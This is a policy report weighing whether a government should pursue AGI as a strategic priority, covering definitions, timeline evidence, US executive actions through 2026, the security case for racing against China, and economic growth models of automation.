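# Should a Government Make AGI a Strategic Priority? The Economic and Security Case For and Against

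## The question, its terms, and what governments have decided so far

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. A handful of companies, most of them American, are trying to build it. A government that accepts they might succeed has to decide whether to pursue AGI as a national goal, help the companies, prepare for the consequences, or try to hold the technology back. The case for pursuing AGI is partly economic (growth and a share of a very large industry) and partly military (a rival may build it first). Opponents answer that a race could end in an accident or war, or that the money would do more good if spent on using existing AI. Some also fear what a state with AGI could do to its own citizens.

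The debate took its present form in November 2024, when a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a crash programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. US officials have since talked about AI in increasingly grand terms, but the government's commitments are much more modest. Understanding how modest they are requires clear definitions of the terms involved.

### What the words mean

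Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many of the most alarming security arguments apply only to superintelligence, though people often conflate it with AGI. The usual argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence relies on an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing. Someone who doubts this argument can believe that AGI is coming soon and still see no reason to rush to build it.

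Transformative AI is defined by its impact on the economy and society, which must be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. AGI might take decades to become transformative if firms and hospitals are slow to use it. Narrower systems, in large enough numbers, might have that impact without AGI.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including nuclear powers. A country could reach AGI a year before anyone else and make a great deal of money from it without gaining such an advantage, because it might still be unable to find and disable another country's missile submarines.

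The frontier means the most capable AI at a given time, and also the firms or states that build it. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests.

Since September 2026, US agencies have used "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, although the phrase already had a technical meaning, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*. A federal document on "super intelligence" may therefore be about school lessons or data-centre permits. Beall (2025) used the word in its older sense in testimony to a House committee, describing a race towards artificial superintelligence that pits humanity "against time and our own creation". Beall warned that any nation, especially a hostile one, could bring on an existential crisis by building it under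 present conditions.

### Five things "strategic priority" can mean

A government that calls AGI a strategic priority could be promising any of the following.

1. Monitor and prepare. The government tests frontier models, hardens power grids and computer networks against AI-assisted attack, and plans for lost jobs. It takes no position on who should build AGI, or whether anyone should.
2. Support private developers. It speeds up permits for data centres, makes more electricity available, lightens regulation and promotes exports. The companies decide what to build.
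3. Run a directed national programme. The state makes reaching AGI an explicit goal and pays for the work. It may own the laboratories or contract with private ones. Either way this is a national AGI effort.
4. Race while slowing rivals. Being first becomes the point. Racing means letting the goal of reaching AGI before others drive one's decisions, at some cost in caution. The government also tries to hold competitors back, for instance by denying them advanced chips.
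5. Agree on joint restraint. Several governments limit or halt the most dangerous development together, and rely on verification, meaning methods by which one state can check that another keeps an agreement.

Joint restraint is at least as demanding for a government as racing, because the government has to negotiate with adversaries, let inspectors near sensitive facilities and forgo some useful technology. The grades therefore don't rank states from timid to bold. A state can also combine grades, for example by blocking chip sales to a rival while leaving its own laboratories entirely to the market.

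Much of the disagreement over AGI policy comes from people arguing about different grades of priority. An economist who wants cheaper power for data centres and a defence analyst who wants a classified laboratory would both say AGI should be a strategic priority, but they would agree on almost nothing else. A critic of racing would say it should not, yet might ask for a testing agency, a hardened grid and an inspection treaty, which together require more government involvement than the economist wants. Evidence that bears on one grade can also be irrelevant to another. If AGI turns out to give no decisive advantage, the case for racing becomes much weaker, but the case for quick permits hardly changes.

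### How soon, and how sure

A government also needs some reason to think AGI is possible within the period it plans for. In 2026, the two kinds of evidence available, measured trends and expert forecasts, suggest rather different decades for its arrival.

The best-known trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI model and plots its success rate against the time each task took the humans. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

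In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. In a November 2026 report on the abilities that matter for AI research, METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If that growth rate, about tenfold per year, continued, the horizon would pass a working month of about 170 hours in autumn 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028.

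That condition is very uncertain, and people disagree about it. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, found the same tenfold yearly pace, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and took it to suggest a median of about three years to AGI. It also expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises treating a chart of software tasks as a countdown to the replacement of knowledge workers in general. The criticism has merit, because the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and much professional work can't be checked that way. But METR also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, which weakens the objection but does not refute it.

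Forecasters give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, polled AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

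The estimates differ partly because the sources measure different things, so both could be right. The institute's milestone is stricter than AGI as defined above. It requires a system to outperform nine in ten professionals in every such occupation, while AGI requires rough parity with skilled people across nearly all tasks. METR's measure is looser, since a model can complete half of a set of programming tasks and still be very bad at negotiating.

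The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress, however. It also forecast METR's measure at the tougher standard of 80% success, which stood at 1.5 hours when the panel was surveyed in the spring. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. If METR's doubling time also holds at the 80% standard, the figure will reach about seven hours by the end of December, twice what the experts and superforecasters expected. If the panel is that far off about software eight months ahead, it could still be right about law and medicine twenty years ahead, but its long-range forecasts would deserve less weight.

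Individual forecasts have also moved in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, three researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier in 2026. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates again. A government that tied its policy to these forecasters' median years would have had to change course twice in eighteen months.

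A government doesn't need a median year to judge AGI possible. The superforecasters in the institute's survey put the chance of their strict milestone at 80%. With a median date of 2047, that implies roughly a 40% chance within about two decades, and this estimate is at the cautious end of the evidence. States buy submarines on longer horizons and for less likely contingencies. The claim that AGI is possible is therefore well supported, but the claim that it is imminent isn't, at least for the full range of cognitive work. The grades of priority differ in how much they depend on AGI being imminent. Preparation makes sense even at quite low odds, while a race that sacrifices caution makes sense only if AGI is close and the winner's lead is worth the risk.

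### The official record

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security side of economic relations with China, was the first official body to propose a national AGI effort. Its November 2024 annual report recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI.

One was broad multiyear contracting authority. Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, but a company deciding whether to build a data centre wants a customer for longer than that. This authority would let the government sign long commitments with AI, cloud and data-centre firms. The other was a DX rating for the goods that AI development needs. US law lets the Pentagon attach a priority rating to an order, which suppliers must then fill ahead of ordinary orders. DX is the highest rating, and the Pentagon keeps it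 for a short list of programmes, including nuclear missiles. With a DX rating, an AGI laboratory waiting for electrical transformers or chips would get them before other buyers.

The Commission defined AGI as systems as good as humans or better in all cognitive domains, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which describes superintelligence. If Congress had followed the recommendation, it would have funded a single goal under a definition that covered both AGI and superintelligence. The Commission only advises, however, and none of the measures that followed set up the programme it wanted.

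The Trump administration's main statement of policy is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in January 2026 that its priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology to partners (Kratsios, 2026). Reaching AGI was not one of the three. Alongside the plan, the president signed orders to speed up federal permits for data centres and promote the export of complete American AI systems, from chips to models. Companies can use these measures as they see fit.

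The Genesis Mission came next, by executive order on 24 November 2025, and it sounds much more like what the Commission had asked for. The order compares the mission with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, as Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* notes, but it directs agencies to use AI for science, and building AGI is not its stated goal. The Department of Energy and its national laboratories are to build a platform that brings federal scientific data together. Associated Press (2025) described the aim as turning government data into discoveries with the help of tech companies and universities. A&O Shearman's *New AI Action Plan executive order* (2025) treats the mission as a continuation of the Action Plan. The mission is a directed national programme and, by the government's account, a large one, with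 15 federal agencies involved.

The US government gave security a higher priority in 2026. An order of 2 June told agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. In August the leading companies met officials at the White House and left with a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the government kept the text private, which annoyed smaller laboratories.

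Then, on 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence", and does almost nothing else. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and that SI covers what federal law already defined as AI, which is a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. The January 2025 order that commissioned the Action Plan relied on the same clause, as the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* shows, so what American policy legally covers has not changed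 since the administration took office.

The order gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The deadline passed on 28 November, and a week later there were no reports that a draft had been delivered. Kratsios may have submitted one privately, but it would not change the law unless Congress acted on it.

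On the same day, the president and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a safety accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they identify. No layer includes a government inspector. The accord creates no legal duty, though it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read it as industry self-regulation made official after an alarming run of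 safety failures, and reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

### Which grade is this?

The US government's site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and "We intend to win it." But it also says the rewards will go to whoever builds the largest "ecosystem", and the initiatives it lists range from Genesis to a competition for schoolchildren. Read with the statutory definition, the sentence commits the United States to leading in every kind of AI, which governments of both parties have wanted for years.

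US policy measures mainly support private developers, with some monitoring and preparation. Companies choose the goals and supply nearly all the money for frontier models, hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The government removes obstacles for them and asks them to act responsibly. It has no laboratory assigned to build AGI, and the two powers the Commission singled out remain proposals.

One can still make a reasonable case that the United States is racing. Racing, as defined above, depends on what drives a government's decisions, so a government can race through private firms without owning any. Washington has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, under rules it has revised several times. It responded to serious safety incidents with a voluntary accord while the president was promising not to stifle the technology. It seems to have traded some caution for speed.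 But the case lacks evidence that AGI in particular is the goal. Pursuit of commercial advantage and a general dislike of regulation would explain the same choices, and China's published plans, which may not be a reliable guide, focus more on spreading AI through industry than on AGI.

Joint restraint is the easiest grade to rule out. According to Wiley, six days before the September order, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation.

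The position may be shifting. In early October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House increasingly sees AI as a security matter. But the force does not amount to a national AGI effort. Evidence of one would be a budget line, priority ratings for chips and power equipment, or a contract that names AGI as the deliverable.

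## The security case for a national AGI effort

People who want Washington to do more than help the companies mostly argue from security. They think the first country to control AGI will be able to dominate the others, and they worry that this country could be China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay whose chapter *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* contains the core of it. The tidiest version comes from two opponents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, boiled the view down to four premises before attacking it:

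1. Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other actor is racing to AGI, or is likely to.

If all four hold, someone will soon be able to dominate everyone else, and a country that holds back will depend on its rival's goodwill. A government that looks after its own interests should therefore race to build AGI.

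A planner in Beijing could make the same argument, because it doesn't depend on the United States being better than China. Aschenbrenner goes further and argues that the world would be better off if democracies won. His reason is that coups and uprisings have threatened every past dictator, but a ruler with an obedient robot army and police force would have little to fear from either. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants to preserve a system that can correct its mistakes.

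The security case depends most on the premise that AGI would give whoever builds it first a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that without such an advantage, there is no point at which the race is won, and losing is much less frightening because the losers can catch up. Aschenbrenner more or less agrees. He thinks the United States could fall behind on hypersonic missiles or stealth and make up for it elsewhere, but could not do the same with superintelligence.

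### How a lead in AI could become military dominance

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give a country a military advantage by speeding up research. The country would have billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and he expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least twenty or thirty years of ordinary progress.

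He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the effect of a gap of that size. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, well dug in and roughly equal in numbers to the American-led coalition. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War doesn't test the hardest part of the claim. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. These are conjectures about technologies nobody has built, and an attacker would have to disable nearly every weapon on the first attempt. The mechanism also requires superintelligence, so AGI would have to set off an intelligence explosion before the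 rival catches up.

Advocates also disagree widely about how much a lead is worth. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, describes a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with ten million working on weapons research and another ten million on drone manufacture. Amodei suggests that a nation three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. That is a gap of about five centuries, whereas Aschenbrenner would equate the same lead with roughly thirty years. Both estimates are guesses, because nobody knows how months of AI progress translate into years of military progress.

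### Why racing looks like the dominant choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here, defecting means racing. They attribute the following payoffs to the view:

| | B does not race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A does not race | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
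| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it is better for A whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. The result is the same for any payoffs in the same order.

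In this table, A has reason to race even if it doesn't fear B. If *p* is the probability that B races, racing is worth 4 − 2*p* to A on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*p*, so racing is better by 1 + *p*. That advantage grows as B becomes more likely to race, but it exists even if B is certain to hold back, because A gains more from dominating than from sharing.

That seems a fair description of Aschenbrenner, who prefers a clear American lead to parity, but not of anyone who wants to race only because China will. Such a person ranks mutual restraint above a solo victory, so evidence about China's intentions matters much more to them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead reject the payoffs because they think racing raises the risk of catastrophes that would hit the winner too.

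Aschenbrenner takes the danger of an accident seriously and argues that a lead would give a country time to be cautious. A country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control and still be well ahead, while a country only two months ahead would lose its lead if it did the same. He considers a treaty fanciful because any government that understood the stakes would see how much it could gain by breaking it. Supporters of racing also argue, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum record, that alignment researchers need powerful models to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI down would slow alignment research too.

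The argument from a lead is coherent, but it depends on the lead being large. Benson Pham's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* (Hamiltonian Journal, 2026), which also favors a national effort, puts the gap between American and Chinese models on standard tests at only months. If Pham is right, the United States doesn't have the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use. It would first have to build one by speeding up, slowing China down or stopping theft. Of these options, speeding up would leave less room for caution in the meantime.

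### Why the state, and what it would do

The four premises are an argument only for racing, which a government could do through private companies. Advocates of a national effort must therefore also argue that those companies can't win safely by themselves. These advocates disagree about what the companies lack, and so about what the state should provide.

Aschenbrenner wants the government to take charge of AGI development. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he argues that laboratories run as startups can't keep out Chinese intelligence. Spies could copy a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, and the American lead would vanish overnight. He thinks this problem alone is almost enough to justify a government project. He also doesn't want a chief executive to control what he regards as the most powerful weapon ever made, and he doubts that competing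 companies could coordinate a pause if safety required one.

He imagines the project as a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government, which wouldn't necessarily involve nationalising anything. The government's relationship with the companies would be like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Allied democracies would join, and other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

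Much of the security case is a forecast. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is the descriptive one that some form of government project will exist by 2027 or 2028. That could still happen, but as of December 2026 the laboratories remain separate companies with a voluntary safety accord. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's dated predictions and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Dubach noted that commercial deals and looser export controls had gone against the security clampdown Aschenbrenner expected.

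The government can give AI companies orders without a national project, however, so it may not need to merge them to control who uses their frontier models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, wants the government to build AGI infrastructure as well as direct the work. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, its January 2025 memo to the president, recommends running several "moonshot" programmes in parallel. One would put a large computing cluster on a military base. A general would run the programme, and the president's AI czar would oversee it. The site would give the government ready access to AGI, and military engineers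 could build there without the usual permit delays. A national infrastructure bank would offer loans, guarantees and equity to attract private money. The National Security Council would also prepare options to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that others turned against the United States.

Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants to merge the laboratories and pool every chip, while the think tank wants several efforts so that one failure doesn't end the programme. It argues that this is affordable because AGI is "not a pure hardware game", but gives no cost estimate. That claim is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's expectation of a single trillion-dollar cluster. If he is right about the hardware, parallel programmes would split the most important resource. In its memo, the think tank also leaves open whether the government should nationalise anything, asking only that someone clarify the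 roles of state and industry.

Pham argues that the government should leave AGI development to companies and supply what they can't get alone. His model is the "arsenal of democracy" of the Second World War, when the US government paid for factories and guaranteed orders while private firms ran production. The comparable shortage today is in grid connections, for which data centres in some places can wait up to seven years. Pham proposes a National AGI Consortium with a private-sector majority on its board. It would coordinate permits and power, share government computing, and fund research that no single firm has reason to pay for, such as alignment benchmarks.

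Pham borrows the consortium's financial design from SEMATECH, which the government and 14 chip companies set up in the 1980s when Japan was overtaking the American industry. Each side paid half of a $200 million annual budget, and SEMATECH could not sell chips. Pham's consortium likewise couldn't develop AGI products, and Congress would have to reauthorise it every five years. He offers these rules as protection against waste and lobbying, and they are sensible. But he also cites OpenAI's plan to spend $115 billion between 2024 and 2029, and matching even a fraction of that would mean managing far more money than SEMATECH did. Better grid connections also wouldn't stop anyone from stealing model weights or settle who commands a superintelligence, the problems that led Aschenbrenner to want a state project.

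Amodei, whose company would be among the main beneficiaries, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and deny adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries and offer a share of AI's benefits to those that supported it. He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently had the upper hand.

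Amodei's 2026 version adds mutual defence, including shared intelligence and production of AI-powered drones, and requires members to reject AI-powered repression at home. He also wants compulsory outside testing of powerful models and government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing partly as refusing such restrictions, so he is not a racer in their sense, though he accepts most of the security premises. He wants the lead to come more from holding China back than from removing limits at home.

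The proposal furthest from the Manhattan Project comes from a former diplomat and a former chief AI officer of the Pentagon. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme as a model because it was civilian and public. They put the cost of either historical programme at about 0.4% of GDP a year, or $100 billion today. The money would go to seven tasks:

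- spreading AI through society
- useful civilian applications
- research directions that companies neglect
- safety and security research
- national data infrastructure
- energy
- diplomacy with China

Chessen and Martell reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that gives a country a decisive advantage just by existing. They expect it to be a general-purpose technology whose value depends on how well a country uses it, and they fear that a secret military programme would destroy public trust. As a warning, they cite American nuclear power, which lost public support even though, by their count, it killed 11 people in 70 years. They still call AGI vital to national security, but the case for racing rests mainly on the premise they reject. They also compare their programme to Apollo, though it has seven goals, most of them open-ended. Apollo was easy to manage because it had one goal,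 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and everyone could see when NASA had reached it.

### Could going faster be safer?

Most advocates of developing AGI quickly see speed as a way to win the race. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that speed could also make war less likely, whoever gets there first. Her chapter opens the debate in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

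Kreps starts from the security dilemma, a standard idea in international relations. When one state arms to protect itself, others can't tell whether it means to attack, so they assume the worst and arm too. Some may decide to strike before they fall further behind. Kreps blames this uncertainty for the repeated crises between Washington and Moscow over Berlin, Korea and Cuba from 1945 to 1962. AI makes the problem worse because progress hidden in code and private data centres is harder for a rival to measure than a missile stockpile.

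On this view, the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when everyone suspects that something transformative is coming but nobody knows how close the other side is. Getting through it faster leaves less time for a fatal misjudgement. AGI might then simulate how a blockade or a set of sanctions would play out and warn leaders where their plans could escalate. Rival governments could run separate systems with shared protocols, and even partial agreement on the likely consequences would give diplomats a starting point for negotiations.

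The argument depends on how much acceleration raises the risk in each year. If it halves the length of the murky period but more than doubles the yearly chance of a crisis, the total risk goes up. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, believes speed has this effect because competitors under pressure cut corners on safety and security. Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Cutting ten years from that wait would remove a lot of exposure to risk. If AGI is three years away, acceleration would remove much less, and governments would lose time they need to prepare.

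She also assumes moderate transparency, in which governments can see each other's test results, computing capacity and similar signals. She concedes that this creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a state that opens up while its rival hides may lose out. A secret project on a military base would eliminate most of the signals she relies on. Her argument therefore supports fast, visible development and counts against the kind of national effort Aschenbrenner wants.

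### Is it really like the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project analogy is popular in Washington. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

Gibbons thinks comparing AGI to nuclear weapons is useful in one respect, as a warning about individual power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a released model does harm when some of its many users misuse it, whereas nuclear weapons stay under government control. A government that thinks of AGI as a bomb may therefore concentrate on building it first and neglect what happens once people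 have access.

The history of the atomic bomb also offers weaker support for racing than it may seem. The United States rushed to build the bomb because it feared a German one. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a full-scale effort in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years and arrive too late to affect the war. The Americans had launched their own full-scale effort only six months earlier, so for most of the Manhattan Project no rival was making a comparable effort.

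Advocates can reasonably reply that American leaders couldn't have known what Hitler would decide, and that underestimating Germany could have been catastrophic. The Lowy Institute notes that the war would surely have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had got the bomb first. This argument justifies starting the bomb project in 1941, but it is a weaker defence of continuing without checking Germany's progress. A government that invokes the precedent today should spend heavily on finding out what China is doing.

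The advocates' best reply is that the Manhattan Project's form of organisation could work for AGI even if AGI is unlike a bomb. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes how the Army built and guarded secret cities and handled the logistics, while scientists made the breakthroughs. A state could do the same for AI researchers without telling them how to do research. Aschenbrenner would also change the parts of the Manhattan Project that fit a democracy badly. Congress and even the vice president knew nothing about it, but he wants Congress involved and suggests Senate confirmation for key officials. He would let companies pursue civilian uses once the initial danger had passed.

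These changes answer some of the complaints about secrecy, but an AGI project would still differ from the Manhattan Project in a practical way. In 1942 there was no private bomb industry, and the government created the laboratories, paid for everything and was the only customer. AGI laboratories already exist, with investors, foreign users and far more money than Washington has offered them. The National Interest (2025) argues that Washington has misread the Manhattan Project and that China is applying its lessons. Whether or not that is right, an American AGI project would have to begin by persuading or forcing rival companies to work together, a problem that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, never faced on anything like this scale.

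## The economic case for a national AGI effort

The economic argument for AGI, unlike the military one, does not require superintelligence or a lead over rivals that lasts until it arrives. If AI could do most of the work that people do at a computer, a country that used it well might grow faster than rich countries ever have, and it would be better off even if every other country did the same.

People who make the economic case for a national AGI effort often combine three claims that each need their own evidence: that AGI would bring large growth, that a country gains by having it sooner, and that a country gains by building it instead of buying it. A finance minister in Canada or South Korea could be certain that AGI will make the world rich and still prefer to let American companies take the risks of developing it, then buy access from them.

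### How AGI could speed up growth

Economists usually explain output (*Y*) in terms of capital such as machines, buildings and software (*K*), labour (*L*) and the stock of ideas (*A*), meaning everything people know about turning inputs into useful things. A textbook version is *Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3). The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers.

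In this formula, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26% if the workforce stays the same, because nobody is free to run the extra ones. The next doubling adds another 26% but costs twice as much. Investment alone can't keep living standards rising, so long-run growth in output per person depends on ideas. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that this growth has averaged about 2% a year in the United States for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

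AGI could let companies build workers the same way they build machines. Doubling both would double output. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) illustrates the effect with round numbers. Each year, a country invests 20% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out. Its capital is worth two and a half years of output, so investment adds 8% to the capital stock, which grows by 3% after wear and tear. With a fixed human workforce, 3% more capital would raise output by about 1% this year and by less each year after that. If machines did all the work, output would rise by the full 3% every year, even without new ideas.

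In a fully automated economy, a new invention would raise the growth rate permanently. Today, an invention makes people richer, but growth then returns to its old rate. If an invention doubled what each machine produces in the automated economy, the same rate of investment would add 16% to the capital stock, and growth would rise from 3% to 11%. A second doubling would raise it to 27%.

AI could also produce the ideas. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find, so the growth rate of ideas is proportional to *R*/*Q*³, where *R* is research effort and *Q* is the existing stock of ideas. Each time the stock doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes eight times as much research effort. The number of human researchers can't grow that quickly. Automated research can grow as fast as the economy that funds it, and in the paper's main calibration a doubling of ideas makes machines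 about 17 times as productive. Once machines do everything, each doubling therefore makes possible more than the eightfold increase in research that the next one requires. In the model, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite on a particular date. In reality, shortages of land, energy or materials would prevent this.

Many AI researchers find something like this plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

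The loop can also stall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress in AI efficiency, which provides more automated researchers for the same money, from progress in capability, which lets them do a larger share of the work. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do take up a growing share of the effective cost of research until they set its pace. Improving only capability leaves too few automated researchers to make use of it.

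### Why a few human tasks could hold everything back

Most economists who study this question expect the same problem across the whole economy. A hospital with free and perfect diagnosis still needs someone to lift the patients. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links", and their other examples include rewiring an old building and helping a person with dementia who is confused at night.

How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below one, tasks are complements, and too little of any task limits total output, however much is done of the others. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5, which makes the arithmetic simple.

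When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the square root of the cost of a unit of output is the average of the square roots of the task costs, weighted by each task's initial share of spending. If all costs start at 1 and AI makes tasks with a share *s* of initial spending free, the square root of the total cost falls to 1 − *s*, so the cost falls to (1 − *s*)². Each unit of the remaining inputs, such as an hour of work, then earns 1/(1 − *s*)² times as much as before.

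That result assumes that displaced workers and machines move to the tasks AI can't do. Jones and Tonetti leave them where they are, which gives a gain of only 1/(1 − *s*) at the same elasticity. The difference is large:

| Share of costs that AI makes free | Output if displaced inputs stay put | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.33 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
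| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 100 times |

The one-third row is probably the closest to AGI without good robots, because Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive labour earns about a third of GDP. Output would roughly double if displaced accountants and programmers found work as nurses and electricians and did it as well as the people already in those jobs. That would be an enormous gain, but it would happen only once.

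Making AI better at tasks it already does has a limited effect on output. If AI takes over tasks that make up half the economy's costs and makes them ten times cheaper, output rises to 2.3 times its original level. Making them a hundred times cheaper raises it to 3.3 times, and even making them free raises it to only 4 times. Extending AI to more tasks has a much larger effect, especially when few remain. If automated tasks were free, extending AI from 90% to 95% of the economy's original costs would raise output from 100 times its original level to 400 times. Bottlenecks therefore still allow spectacular growth, but most of it would come after AI can do nearly everything.

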